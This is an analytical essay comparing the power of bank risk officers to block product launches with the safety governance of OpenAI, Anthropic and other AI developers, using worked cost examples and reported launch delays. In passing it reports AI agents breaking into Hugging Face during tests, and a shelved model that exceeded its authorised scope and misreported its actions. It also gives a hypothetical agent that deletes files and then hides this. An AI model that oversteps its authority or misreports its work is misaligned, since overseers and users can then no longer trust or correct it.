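If the business will not accept the limits reviewers set on a product, somebody has to be able to refuse the launch. Neither EU nor American law gives a bank's head of risk that power, but EU law protects their access to the board, where they can argue against a launch that management wants. At OpenAI, by contrast, a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release, but the staff who review the model have no guaranteed way of reaching the committee.

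### What a bank's head of risk can do

The EU's Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to have an independent risk function with enough authority and resources to do its job. The head of risk must be able to report directly to the supervisory side of the board, without going through management, and warn it about risks that affect the bank. She cannot be removed without the supervisory side's approval, which makes it safer for her to raise concerns. But the directive does not require her consent for any launch.

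The EBA's 2021 guidelines go a little further and say that the head of risk should be able to challenge decisions by management and the board, and that the bank should record the grounds for any objections. If a bank gives the head of risk a veto over decisions made below board level, it should define which decisions the veto covers, how the business can appeal and how the board is involved. Under the guidelines, the business units and ultimately the board remain accountable for the decisions.

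The strength of such a veto depends mostly on who hears the appeal. If the head of risk refuses the illustrative five-year note and the head of trading appeals to an executive committee chaired by the chief executive, the business side can still overrule the head of risk. She has a full veto only if the appeal goes to the non-executive directors.

Even the weaker version, a veto that the desk can appeal, helps her because the note stays off the market during the appeal and the desk has to persuade somebody to restart the launch. If she could only escalate, she would have to persuade somebody to stop a launch that was already going ahead. A desk that is unsure of its hedge may prefer to redesign the note rather than appeal.

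American rules also focus on giving risk officers access to the board. Under Federal Reserve rules, the chief risk officer of a large bank group reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The OCC's 2014 standards for large national banks give the chief risk executive unrestricted access to the board and require the board or its risk committee to approve that executive's appointment and removal. Risk staff should also tell the board about significant cases where they and the business assess a risk differently. For new products, the OCC asks management only to consult risk staff.

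Banks can still require the risk function to sign off on every new product, as the industry recommended after the 2008 crisis, but outsiders can't easily tell how many do.

### What OpenAI's safety reviewers can do

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The group also cannot block a launch by delaying. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, leadership can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". If the group asks for two more weeks of testing, for example, the chief executive can launch after one. The framework forbids releasing a model with "High" capability unless the safeguards are sufficient, but the chief executive makes that judgement himself.

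There is a reasonable case for the rule, because a group that could hold up a launch indefinitely by not answering would have a veto without having to give reasons. But the rule also removes the main advantage of joint approval, which is that the business has to wait for an answer. A deadline for the group to respond would have dealt with stalling with less of a drawback.

The group does have the final say on two earlier questions. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm, and it decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model. A model outside the framework skips the review. But the chair makes any final decisions for the group, and leadership appoints both the chair and the members. OpenAI expects the chair's role to rotate.

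The framework also gives the group no right to take a rejected recommendation to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, but those reports come from leadership, which rejected the recommendation. The reviewers may still get a hearing, since OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) promised the committee "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. A bank's head of risk can go to the board without an invitation.

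Ordinary employees can report suspected breaches of the framework. They can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the group's recommendation, subject to limits for very sensitive information. This probably makes a chief executive more careful about overriding the group, because colleagues can find out, but it doesn't stop the launch.

An objection also needs evidence. In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI assigned its Preparedness team to do the technical work and report regularly to the advisory group. Constantin reported that it is disputed whether OpenAI has kept this team. Without the team, the group would have the same formal rights but less evidence to support an argument against a launch.

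These rules may soon change. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework because models were reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest, and there is no replacement among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page. Under the current framework, the advisory group reviews every covered deployment, but OpenAI wrote in a November post about safety reviews at each stage of development that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. If the new version also uses "may", the group could lose its guaranteed review of each launch, although a blog post is weak evidence of how OpenAI will write the rule.

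### The agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The OpenAI nonprofit controls the corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, each obtained safety commitments in return for not objecting to the change.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power.

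Without the clause about thresholds, a company can answer any objection by pointing out that the model passed its tests. But a model can stay below a limit because of how staff measured it, as the example of three small changes in one update showed. The clause lets the committee object without having to prove that the tests were wrong.

In 2024, before the agreements, OpenAI announced that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. In the agreements, OpenAI also made a promise to two outside authorities. The California agreement can end only if both sides agree in writing, and disputes over it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI must also give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

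This power is a veto over the company's management, because the chief executive cannot lawfully release a model that the committee has halted. The committee's power is less certain against the rest of the nonprofit's board, which created the committee and defined its authority in a written resolution of September 2024. OpenAI promised California that the committee "will continue to have" its power, but the same paragraph requires only notice of material changes, not consent. If the board weakened the committee after giving notice, a court might have to decide which sentence prevails.

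OpenAI also agreed that the company and the nonprofit would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Like joint approval, this right could delay a launch until the committee answers. OpenAI has not published the contract, which would show whether the right works this way for an ordinary model release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose September update was signed by staff from two advocacy groups, points out that OpenAI also hasn't publicly explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision.

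OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission when they decide on safety and security, not shareholders' financial interests. Few bank directors work under such a rule. It binds the board and the members of the committee, but the chief executive usually makes the release decision as a manager. The rule covers his votes as a director, but the California Attorney General's text does not clearly extend it to his decision to launch.

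### Whether the committee is independent enough to use its power

When OpenAI made the committee an independent board body in 2024, its members were Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, who became chair; Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Under the agreements, the chair cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the papers its directors get. Kolter was still chair in September 2026.

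He was also the only nonprofit director who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised to add a second such director within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, it had not named one by September, and the two directors added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. The campaigners note that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Directors with such ties can still vote to stop a launch, but they have a commercial reason to want the product.

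The committee consists of part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The company must lend the nonprofit any personnel and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles disagreements. The committee could therefore ask for help, but the borrowed employees would be checking the work of the company that pays them.

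Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of work differently at the *Musk v. Altman* trial. Asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, he called the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Given the question, he was not denying the committee's powers, but his answer suggests that he expects the company to do the safety work and therefore to supply most of the information about it.

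The committee can only stop something it knows about. Its authority covers development as well as release, so it could presumably have intervened in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard of this or of earlier incidents. The campaigners opposed the restructuring and read the record critically, but they also credit the committee with using its powers, as the next section describes.

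California sued both the nonprofit and the company in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, under state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, that they knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The allegations are unproven. If the state wins, a judge could order changes to how OpenAI develops models, and that order would also bind the committee.

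### Other AI developers

Anthropic adopted something closer to joint approval. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient and whether to deploy it. Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.

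Formally, the officer could have blocked a launch by withholding one of the two consents, but the policy did not specify what would happen if the two approvers disagreed. From October 2024, the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. He knew the models far better than a bank's head of risk knows a new note. But a bank would have counted him as first line, because he also helped to lead the research that produced the models.

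In frameworks published in 2025, Google, Microsoft and Meta gave the launch decision to groups or executives. Google DeepMind sent its plans for models near a danger threshold to internal councils, one of which also made the release decisions on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for its AI governance programme or their delegates made the final decision, and at Meta a leadership team did. A council can refuse a launch, so outsiders mainly need to know who sits on it and whether anyone above it can reverse its decision.

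The table lists the formal rights in each case. The rows for Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta describe the 2024 and 2025 versions.

| | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who appoints and can dismiss the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU bank, no veto | Risk and compliance staff | Product committee or management | Board | Bank appoints; removal needs approval from the board's supervisory side |
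| EU bank that grants a veto | Risk and compliance staff | Management, but the head of risk can refuse | Whoever hears the appeal | As above |
| Large US bank | Risk staff | Management | Board | Board or its risk committee approves both |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Safety and Security Committee can halt a release; board can reverse a decision | Leadership appoints for one year; no stated protection against dismissal |
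| Anthropic | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No separate appeal; board and Trust hear before launch | No stated rule |
| Google, Microsoft, Meta | Review teams | Internal council or senior executives | No stated rule | No stated rule |

The AI developers are probably weakest on the last column. A reviewer whose job depends on the person she is objecting to may hold back some objections, whatever her formal rights. OpenAI could fix this without giving its advisory group a veto. It could have the committee approve the appointment and removal of the group's chair, as large American banks do for their chief risk executive, and let the chair take any rejected recommendation to the committee while the launch is on hold.

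### The case for a veto and the case against

The main argument for a veto is that it still works when everyone else wants to launch. A chief executive who hears an objection the day before a launch can see that a delay would lose sales and annoy partners, while the harm the objecting officer describes may never happen. A veto lets the officer stop the product even if she can't persuade the chief executive, which an escalation right does not. It may also improve the proposals she receives, because a trading desk that knows she can refuse has a reason to sort out its hedge before asking for approval.

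Opponents of a veto argue that it makes sponsors feel less responsible. A sponsor may start to treat the head of risk's signature as proof that a product is safe and check it less carefully himself. This is a good reason for the EBA's insistence that the business stays accountable. A bank can reduce the problem by making the sponsor sign first, and by counting losses against his bonus even if risk staff approved the product.

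A veto can also make the officer timid. The profit lost by refusing a product is easy to see, but few people will ever know whether the product would have failed. If she alone makes the decision, she alone takes the blame, so she may save her veto for extreme cases. An officer who can only pass her concerns upwards risks less each time and may speak up more often. But she could also speak up less often, since people whose concerns are always overruled tend to stop raising them.

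Another objection is that the officer knows the product's risks but may not know everything else that matters to the decision. The board may know that the bank is about to sell the whole business, or that clients will buy a worse product from a competitor if this one is delayed. Leaving the decision to her superiors lets them weigh such facts, but the benefit depends on how good their judgment is and whether their bonuses depend on the launch.

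Neither right helps if the officer misses the danger, as UBS's risk staff did.

### A hundred launches

In an invented example, a firm proposes 100 launches, of which 5 are dangerous. The risk officer objects to 4 of the dangerous launches and 10 of the safe ones. If she has a veto, the firm stops all 14, and one dangerous product reaches the market. If she can only escalate her objections, the outcome depends on which ones her superiors uphold.

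Now suppose she can only escalate, and her superiors uphold 30% of her objections at random. On average they stop 1.2 dangerous launches and 3 safe ones, and 3.8 dangerous launches go ahead. The superiors might still think they are judging well, because only 4 of her 14 objections (29%) are right and they uphold about that share. But they choose at random, so most of the objections they uphold are wrong.

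Skilled superiors do much better. If they uphold three of her four correct objections and one of her ten mistaken ones, the firm stops three dangerous launches and one safe one. Superiors under pressure to launch might uphold 10% of her objections whether or not she is right, which would stop an average of 0.4 dangerous launches and one safe one. That is hardly better than having no officer.

To compare these results, the firm has to estimate the cost of both kinds of mistake. In the earlier examples of the five-year note, the bank loses €16 million if the hedge works badly and €4 million in first-year fees if it wrongly refuses the note. For an AI model, the assumed costs are €1 billion in damage from a dangerous launch and €10 million from wrongly stopping a safe one.

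| Arrangement | Dangerous launches that go ahead | Safe launches stopped | Cost at the bank (€ million) | Cost at the AI developer (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No objections upheld | 5 | 0 | 80 | 5,000 |
| Escalation, pressured superiors | 4.6 | 1 | 78 | 4,610 |
| Escalation, 30% upheld at random | 3.8 | 3 | 73 | 3,830 |
| Escalation, skilled superiors | 2 | 1 | 36 | 2,010 |
| Veto | 1 | 10 | 56 | 1,100 |

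Compared with escalation to skilled superiors, a veto stops one more dangerous launch and nine more safe ones. The veto is therefore better whenever a dangerous launch causes more than nine times the loss of wrongly stopping a safe one. That ratio is 4 for the bank's note, so escalation to skilled superiors is better there, and 100 for the AI developer's model, so the veto is much better there.

Upholding objections at random is never the best policy. If a dangerous launch is more than 2.5 times as bad as wrongly stopping a safe one, the firm should uphold every objection from this officer, and below that ratio it should uphold none. Upholding a random 30% only makes sense as a compromise between people who disagree about how bad each mistake is.

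To do as well as the veto at the AI developer, the skilled superiors would have to uphold at least 97.5% of correct objections, even if they never upheld a mistaken one. Few executives could do this under a launch deadline, especially when more than two-thirds of the objections they hear are wrong.

The example so far assumes that a veto changes nobody's behaviour. Suppose the officer becomes timid and objects to only 2 dangerous launches and 2 safe ones. At the bank, the cost stays at €56 million, because the losses from the extra bad notes equal the gains from the good ones she no longer refuses. At the AI developer, the cost rises from €1.1 billion to about €3 billion, which is worse than escalating to skilled superiors. An AI developer that gives someone a veto therefore has to protect that person's job and pay, or it may lose most of the veto's benefit.

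Careless sponsors do less damage in this example. Suppose sponsors relax and dangerous proposals double from 5 to 10, while the officer still catches 80% of them and stops 10 safe ones. Two dangerous launches then go ahead, the same number as with skilled superiors and careful sponsors, and the AI developer's cost is €2.1 billion. A veto would do worse than escalation to superiors who choose at random only if sponsors became far more careless than that.

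The euro figures for the AI developer are guesses. A chief executive who counts only the company's own losses might put the loss from a dangerous launch at €50 million instead of €1 billion. The ratio then falls from 100 to 5, and leaving the decision with skilled superiors looks cheaper than a veto. This is a good reason to give the veto to someone who must count harm to outsiders, as members of OpenAI's committee must if they take its mission seriously.

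## How often risk functions have stopped or delayed a launch

Few firms publish how often their reviewers reject a launch. Banks keep their approval files private, and AI developers announce launches more readily than delays. At least one figure for OpenAI became public because Elon Musk sued the company.

### Two formal requests at OpenAI

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial on 12 May 2026. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

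Six months before he testified, Kolter declined to say whether OpenAI's safety committee had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, saying its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025). His testimony was under oath, so it is better evidence than a company statement. But the campaigners point out that the public still doesn't know when or why the committee used its powers.

The committee became an independent board body in September 2024, so Kolter was describing about 20 months of work. It is hard to say whether two formal requests in that time is a lot without knowing how many models the committee reviewed. It would have formally delayed 20% of them if it reviewed 10, but 5% if it reviewed 40.

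The lack of pushback may mean that management accepts the committee's requests because it knows the committee could halt the release anyway, or that the committee asks only for delays management can easily accept, perhaps because the model is running late. The two sides have apparently never had a serious dispute over a release, so it is unclear which would prevail.

The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. If a model has to wait while the committee collects data for its final review, the committee comes close to having joint approval in practice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks this power because the chief executive can decide without waiting for it. The two delays Kolter counted therefore came from part-time directors, and he didn't say in his testimony whether the advisory group had raised the problem first.

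### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the press reported that OpenAI would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Reuters (2026) wrote in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had planned to release it publicly in October, but that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. There was also concern about how accurately it told users what it had done.

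Both faults matter most when a model acts for somebody. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a shared folder, and the agent goes beyond its scope by also deleting a colleague's files to make the folder tidier. If it then reports that it only renamed some documents, the user has no reason to look for the missing files.

Scientists who commented the next day mostly welcomed the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had reached the decision, and said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

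This is the clearest public case of test results stopping a model that was close to release, but it is unclear who made the decision. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* includes it in a list of recent incidents and attributes it to safety concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers, who cannot decide on a release themselves. The chief executive may have followed the advisory group's advice, or the board committee may have asked for another delay. He may also have needed no persuading, because the decision came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and in the same month that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

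If the committee did ask, this would be at least its third formal request, because Kolter testified four months earlier.

### Three delays at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several delays in an essay of 30 November 2026, and some news reports conflated them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but the passage he quotes from the essay describes two other decisions and gives no length for either.

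In one of them, Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers, the software that detects harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models, so it paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve them. This is the closest of the three to a refused launch. In the other, Anthropic delayed a model's full internal deployment and limited what its staff could do with it while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

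Anthropic's six-week delay applies to a model it has not yet trained. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, says that Anthropic moved pretraining, the initial training stage, from November to January. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training, and no incident had prompted the decision. A bank would be doing something similar if it told a desk to stop designing a product until the bank's systems could handle it. Smaller-scale internal research continues in the meantime, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

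None of these reports attributes any of the three decisions to a risk officer or board committee. The Responsible Scaling Officer may have withheld the consent that the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required for a general release, or Amodei may have decided first and the officer agreed. Amodei, the chief executive, announced the delays himself in an essay that also proposes new laws, so they look like his decisions.

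| Decision | Who said no, as far as is public | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two models, before May 2026 | Board committee, by formal request | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI: other models, before May 2026 | Board committee, by asking for data | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | The company, after concerns from its researchers | No new date reported |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Announced by the chief executive | Until the classifiers improve |
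| Anthropic: full internal use of one model | Announced by the chief executive | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic: pretraining of the next model | Announced by the chief executive | At least six weeks |

Nobody on the business side can overrule a chief executive's refusal, and it can cover training and internal use as well as the launch. But it is not evidence that a reviewer could stop a launch the chief executive wants, and the chief executive can end the delay at any time.

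Anthropic may have decided on the training delay before its shares began trading on 19 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, calls the delay the company's first major public decision about a model release since the listing. However, *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that the company's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay to pretraining of "more than a month". If so, Anthropic first disclosed the delay to investors, as a risk to its business. The blogger believes that Anthropic did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but he points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date.

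It is also unclear how much the delays hurt the developers commercially. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened and closed 15.9% higher. According to Tech Trenches, index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, so the rise does not prove that investors liked the delay, but it is hard to see it as a penalty. Anthropic also kept releasing products. Scripps News mentions updates to its Mythos and Fable models in recent months, and the blog dates the latest of these to 9 November.

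An earlier delay may have had a larger commercial effect. According to the blog, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims more broadly that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points". Only the company has the figures to check this.

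Anthropic is also trying out a rule that applies even if nobody objects. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Reviewers get two weeks without having to argue for them, although someone still has to decide which research counts as safety work.

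### How bank risk managers gain and lose influence

No bank has given a public answer like Kolter's, so much of what outsiders know about risk managers' influence comes from researchers who interviewed them. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) combines detailed case studies of two banks with 53 interviews at five others, conducted between 2001 and 2010. Some risk functions were enthusiastic about numbers and focused on measuring risk. Others doubted how much models could capture and instead gave top managers scenarios and expert opinions on emerging problems.

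A risk function that relies on measurement can defend its refusal with a number, but it has little other basis for objecting if the number is wrong, as value at risk was at UBS. A risk function that relies on judgement can object to a product that looks safe in the models, but the desk can more easily dismiss the objection as opinion. Such a function also has to work closely with the managers it advises, so it may lose some independence.

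Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015), in *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?*, followed risk managers at two large British banks. They found that a formal seat on a committee was not enough to give risk managers influence. Influence depended heavily on the tools they built, such as reports and planning methods, and on whether other managers could use and understand them. Risk managers who kept adapting their tools to their users, and stayed involved in interpreting the results, gained more say in important decisions.

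This suggests that a risk manager reviewing a new product achieves more by giving the desk a stress test it can run itself than by criticising its hedge in the final meeting, because the desk would find the problem while it could still change the note. The same is probably true of AI developers, whose product teams can run safety evaluations during development. These studies cover only a few banks and do not measure losses, so they can explain how risk managers gain influence but cannot show whether that influence makes a bank safer.

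Risk managers can also lose their influence quickly. Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank that had to be rescued in 2008. In February 2009 he told a parliamentary committee that the bank had dismissed him for warning colleagues that it was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. HBOS denied this, and a KPMG investigation it had commissioned rejected his allegations. James Crosby, who was chief executive when Moore was dismissed, also denied them but resigned as deputy chairman of the financial regulator soon after Moore's evidence became public.

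The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013), in *'An Accident Waiting to Happen'*, later found that the group risk function had little status compared with the business divisions, and that successive heads of risk lacked experience in the field. This supports Moore's general picture of the bank but does not establish why he lost his job. The findings also match his warnings only in part, because he was mainly concerned with sales to ordinary customers, whereas the commission traced most of the damage to corporate lending, foreign expansion and the bank's own investments.

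Even a disputed dismissal can affect other risk staff. A colleague who sees the head of regulatory risk leave after objecting may reasonably decide to object less often, and the objections she withholds will not appear in any approval file. The EU's protection against dismissal is meant for such cases, but it covers only the head of risk, not the analysts who write the assessments.

### Whether banks with stronger risk functions did better

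Statistical studies can cover many more banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of the risk function at 74 large American bank groups. The index includes whether the bank has a chief risk officer, whether that officer is a senior executive, how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee is. The pay comparison is useful because it gives some idea of the officer's standing inside the bank, whatever the bank's policy says.

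Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and better profits and share returns. They also had lower tail risk, measured by the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, found that American banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and returns on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. In the crisis, better returns mostly meant smaller losses. More familiar measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with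 worse results.

Neither study observed a product committee. A bank with a respected chief risk officer may have refused more bad products, but it may equally have set lower limits, lent to safer borrowers or sold its mortgage bonds earlier.

Careful banks may also simply choose strong risk functions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 cautious banks each lose 2% of their assets in a crisis and 100 bold banks each lose 6%, and that risk functions have no effect on these losses. If 80 of the cautious banks and 20 of the bold ones have strong risk functions, the banks with strong risk functions lose 2.8% on average and the others lose 5.2%. A researcher who saw only these averages might wrongly conclude that a strong risk function prevents nearly half of a bank's losses.

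There is some evidence that caution is a lasting trait. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2012), in *This Time Is the Same*, found that banks whose shares did badly in the 1998 financial crisis also tended to do badly in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli reduce this problem by following the same banks over many years, which lets them control for each bank's permanent traits. They cannot fully rule out a change that affects both the risk function and the bank's risk-taking. For example, a new board might appoint a powerful chief risk officer and cut back risky lending in the same year, and the cut would be wrongly attributed to the officer.

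The bias can also run the other way, since a bank that plans to take more risk has more need of good risk staff. Later work on board risk committees gives this idea some support. After the crisis, American law required such committees at larger listed banks, including some that had not chosen to have one. Stulz, Tompkins, Williamson and Ye (2021), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found that many large and complex banks had already set one up voluntarily, and that creating one did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be useful because its job is to help the board take the right amount of risk, which may not mean taking less.

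This does not contradict the earlier studies, because a committee of directors differs from a powerful chief risk officer. But it gives regulators reason to doubt that requiring every bank to copy careful banks' structure would alone reduce losses.

### Why few refusals prove little

Suppose, as another invented example, that the desks at each of three banks have 100 product ideas, 20 of them dangerous. At the first bank, risk staff see the ideas early. The desks drop 8 of the dangerous ones and fix 9, so 92 proposals reach the committee, 3 of them dangerous. At the other two banks, all 100 ideas go straight to the committee.

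| | Proposals at committee | Dangerous among them | Refused | Dangerous products launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early advice, alert committee | 92 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| No early advice, moderate committee | 100 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| No early advice, passive committee | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

For simplicity, every refusal in the table is assumed to be correct. The bank with the best results refuses about 2% of proposals. The second bank refuses 5% but launches 15 times as many dangerous products as the best bank. The worst bank refuses none. An outsider who ranked the three by refusals would put the second bank first and see little difference between the other two.

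A count of refusals also leaves out launches that never reached a reviewer. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer contended OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. If that is true, the count would not include that launch.

Better figures would include proposals that sponsors withdrew or changed after risk staff commented, and objections that were overruled. Kolter's remark about requests for data is valuable because it covers delays that a count of formal requests leaves out. Even these figures need care, because a desk may lose interest in a proposal, withdraw it and blame the reviewers. Similarly, a risk officer who is never overruled may be very powerful or may object only when she is sure to win.

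## What launch deadlines do to the review

A risk officer's chance of getting a product changed depends partly on when she objects. The desk can change a hedge while it is still designing the product, but if she objects a week before launch, when the bank has already told its largest clients the date, she is asking colleagues to break a promise to those clients.

### How testing loses its time

Firms set launch dates early so that sales staff can plan campaigns, partners can prepare their own products, and engineers can reserve servers. Nobody yet knows how long development will take, so the date is a guess, usually an optimistic one. When development overruns, the delay cuts into the time for testing, because staff can't fully test an unfinished product.

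Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI developer announces a launch in 12 weeks. It plans eight weeks to finish the model and four weeks for four testers, each working 37.5 hours a week, to look for flaws, a total of 600 hours of testing. Development takes 11 weeks instead of eight, and the launch date stays the same. The overrun is less than 40% of the planned development time, but it removes 75% of the testing and leaves 150 hours.

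Until the firm announces a launch date, the sponsor must show that the product is ready. After that, the launch goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, so the reviewer must show that a delay is worth the trouble. She has to do this with a quarter of the evidence she expected. She also looks like the cause of the delay because she is asking for more time, even though the sponsor's team used up the time she had.

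Joint approval protects her only in part. The launch can't go ahead without her signature, but she may sign earlier than she would like.

### What the lost hours would have found

If a flaw surfaces on average once per 200 tester-hours, and every hour is equally likely to reveal it, the chance of missing it in T hours is e^(−T/200). Testers would find it 95% of the time with 600 hours, but only 53% of the time with 150. A flaw that surfaces once per 2,000 hours is hard to find on either schedule.

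| Tester-hours | Finds a flaw that surfaces once per 200 hours | Finds a flaw that surfaces once per 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 53% | 7% |
| 600 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,200 | 99.8% | 45% |

A clean result is also less informative after a short test. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the model has the more common flaw. If she finds nothing in 600 hours, she can lower that to about 3%, but if she finds nothing in 150 hours, it is still 24%. If the test report doesn't state the hours, the committee can't tell whether the model is fairly safe or was barely tested.

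The formula is a simplification, since testers get better at attacking a model as they learn how it behaves, so an overrun may remove their most productive weeks. The developer could bring in 16 testers for the one remaining week and still get 600 hours, but nobody would have time to repair a serious flaw found on the last afternoon and test the repair.

### Growth pressure at banks

The clearest banking example of a rushed launch is UBS's in-house hedge fund, Dillon Read Capital Management. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that UBS had planned it "under intense time pressure" and implemented it unsatisfactorily. The hurry also did harm that loss figures don't include. When UBS closed the fund in 2007, senior managers spent considerable time merging its staff and positions back into the investment bank, when UBS could still have reduced its subprime holdings. The Commission concluded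 that the fund had diverted their attention from more important matters.

UBS had publicly set itself the goal of making its investment bank a market leader. Managers concluded that it had lost ground to direct competitors, above all in fixed income. According to the Commission, the pressure to catch up created a climate in which several of the later mistakes became possible. The comparison with competitors seems to have pushed UBS only to expand. When some of them began cutting back their securitisation business in the third quarter of 2006, UBS kept expanding.

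Supervisors saw similar pressure at other firms. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Self-Assessment Template* (2009) repeats a finding from its 2008 review that firms with large unexpected losses "typically appeared to have been under pressure" in the short term. They had either expanded a business beyond what its controls could handle or tried to defend a leading market position. In some cases, concern for the firm's reputation may also have led managers to make aggressive decisions.

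This evidence concerns growth targets more than launch dates, but both can reduce the time reviewers have for each product. If a desk doubles the number of products it proposes and the bank hires no more control staff, those staff have half as much time for each product. In the same document, the banking industry advised involving the risk function from the start of business planning, so that it can test revenue targets against the risk the firm is willing to take.

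### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its model GPT-4o into one week. The company's leaders had set a May launch date, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Three people familiar with the matter said some safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests required by the company's new Preparedness Framework, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

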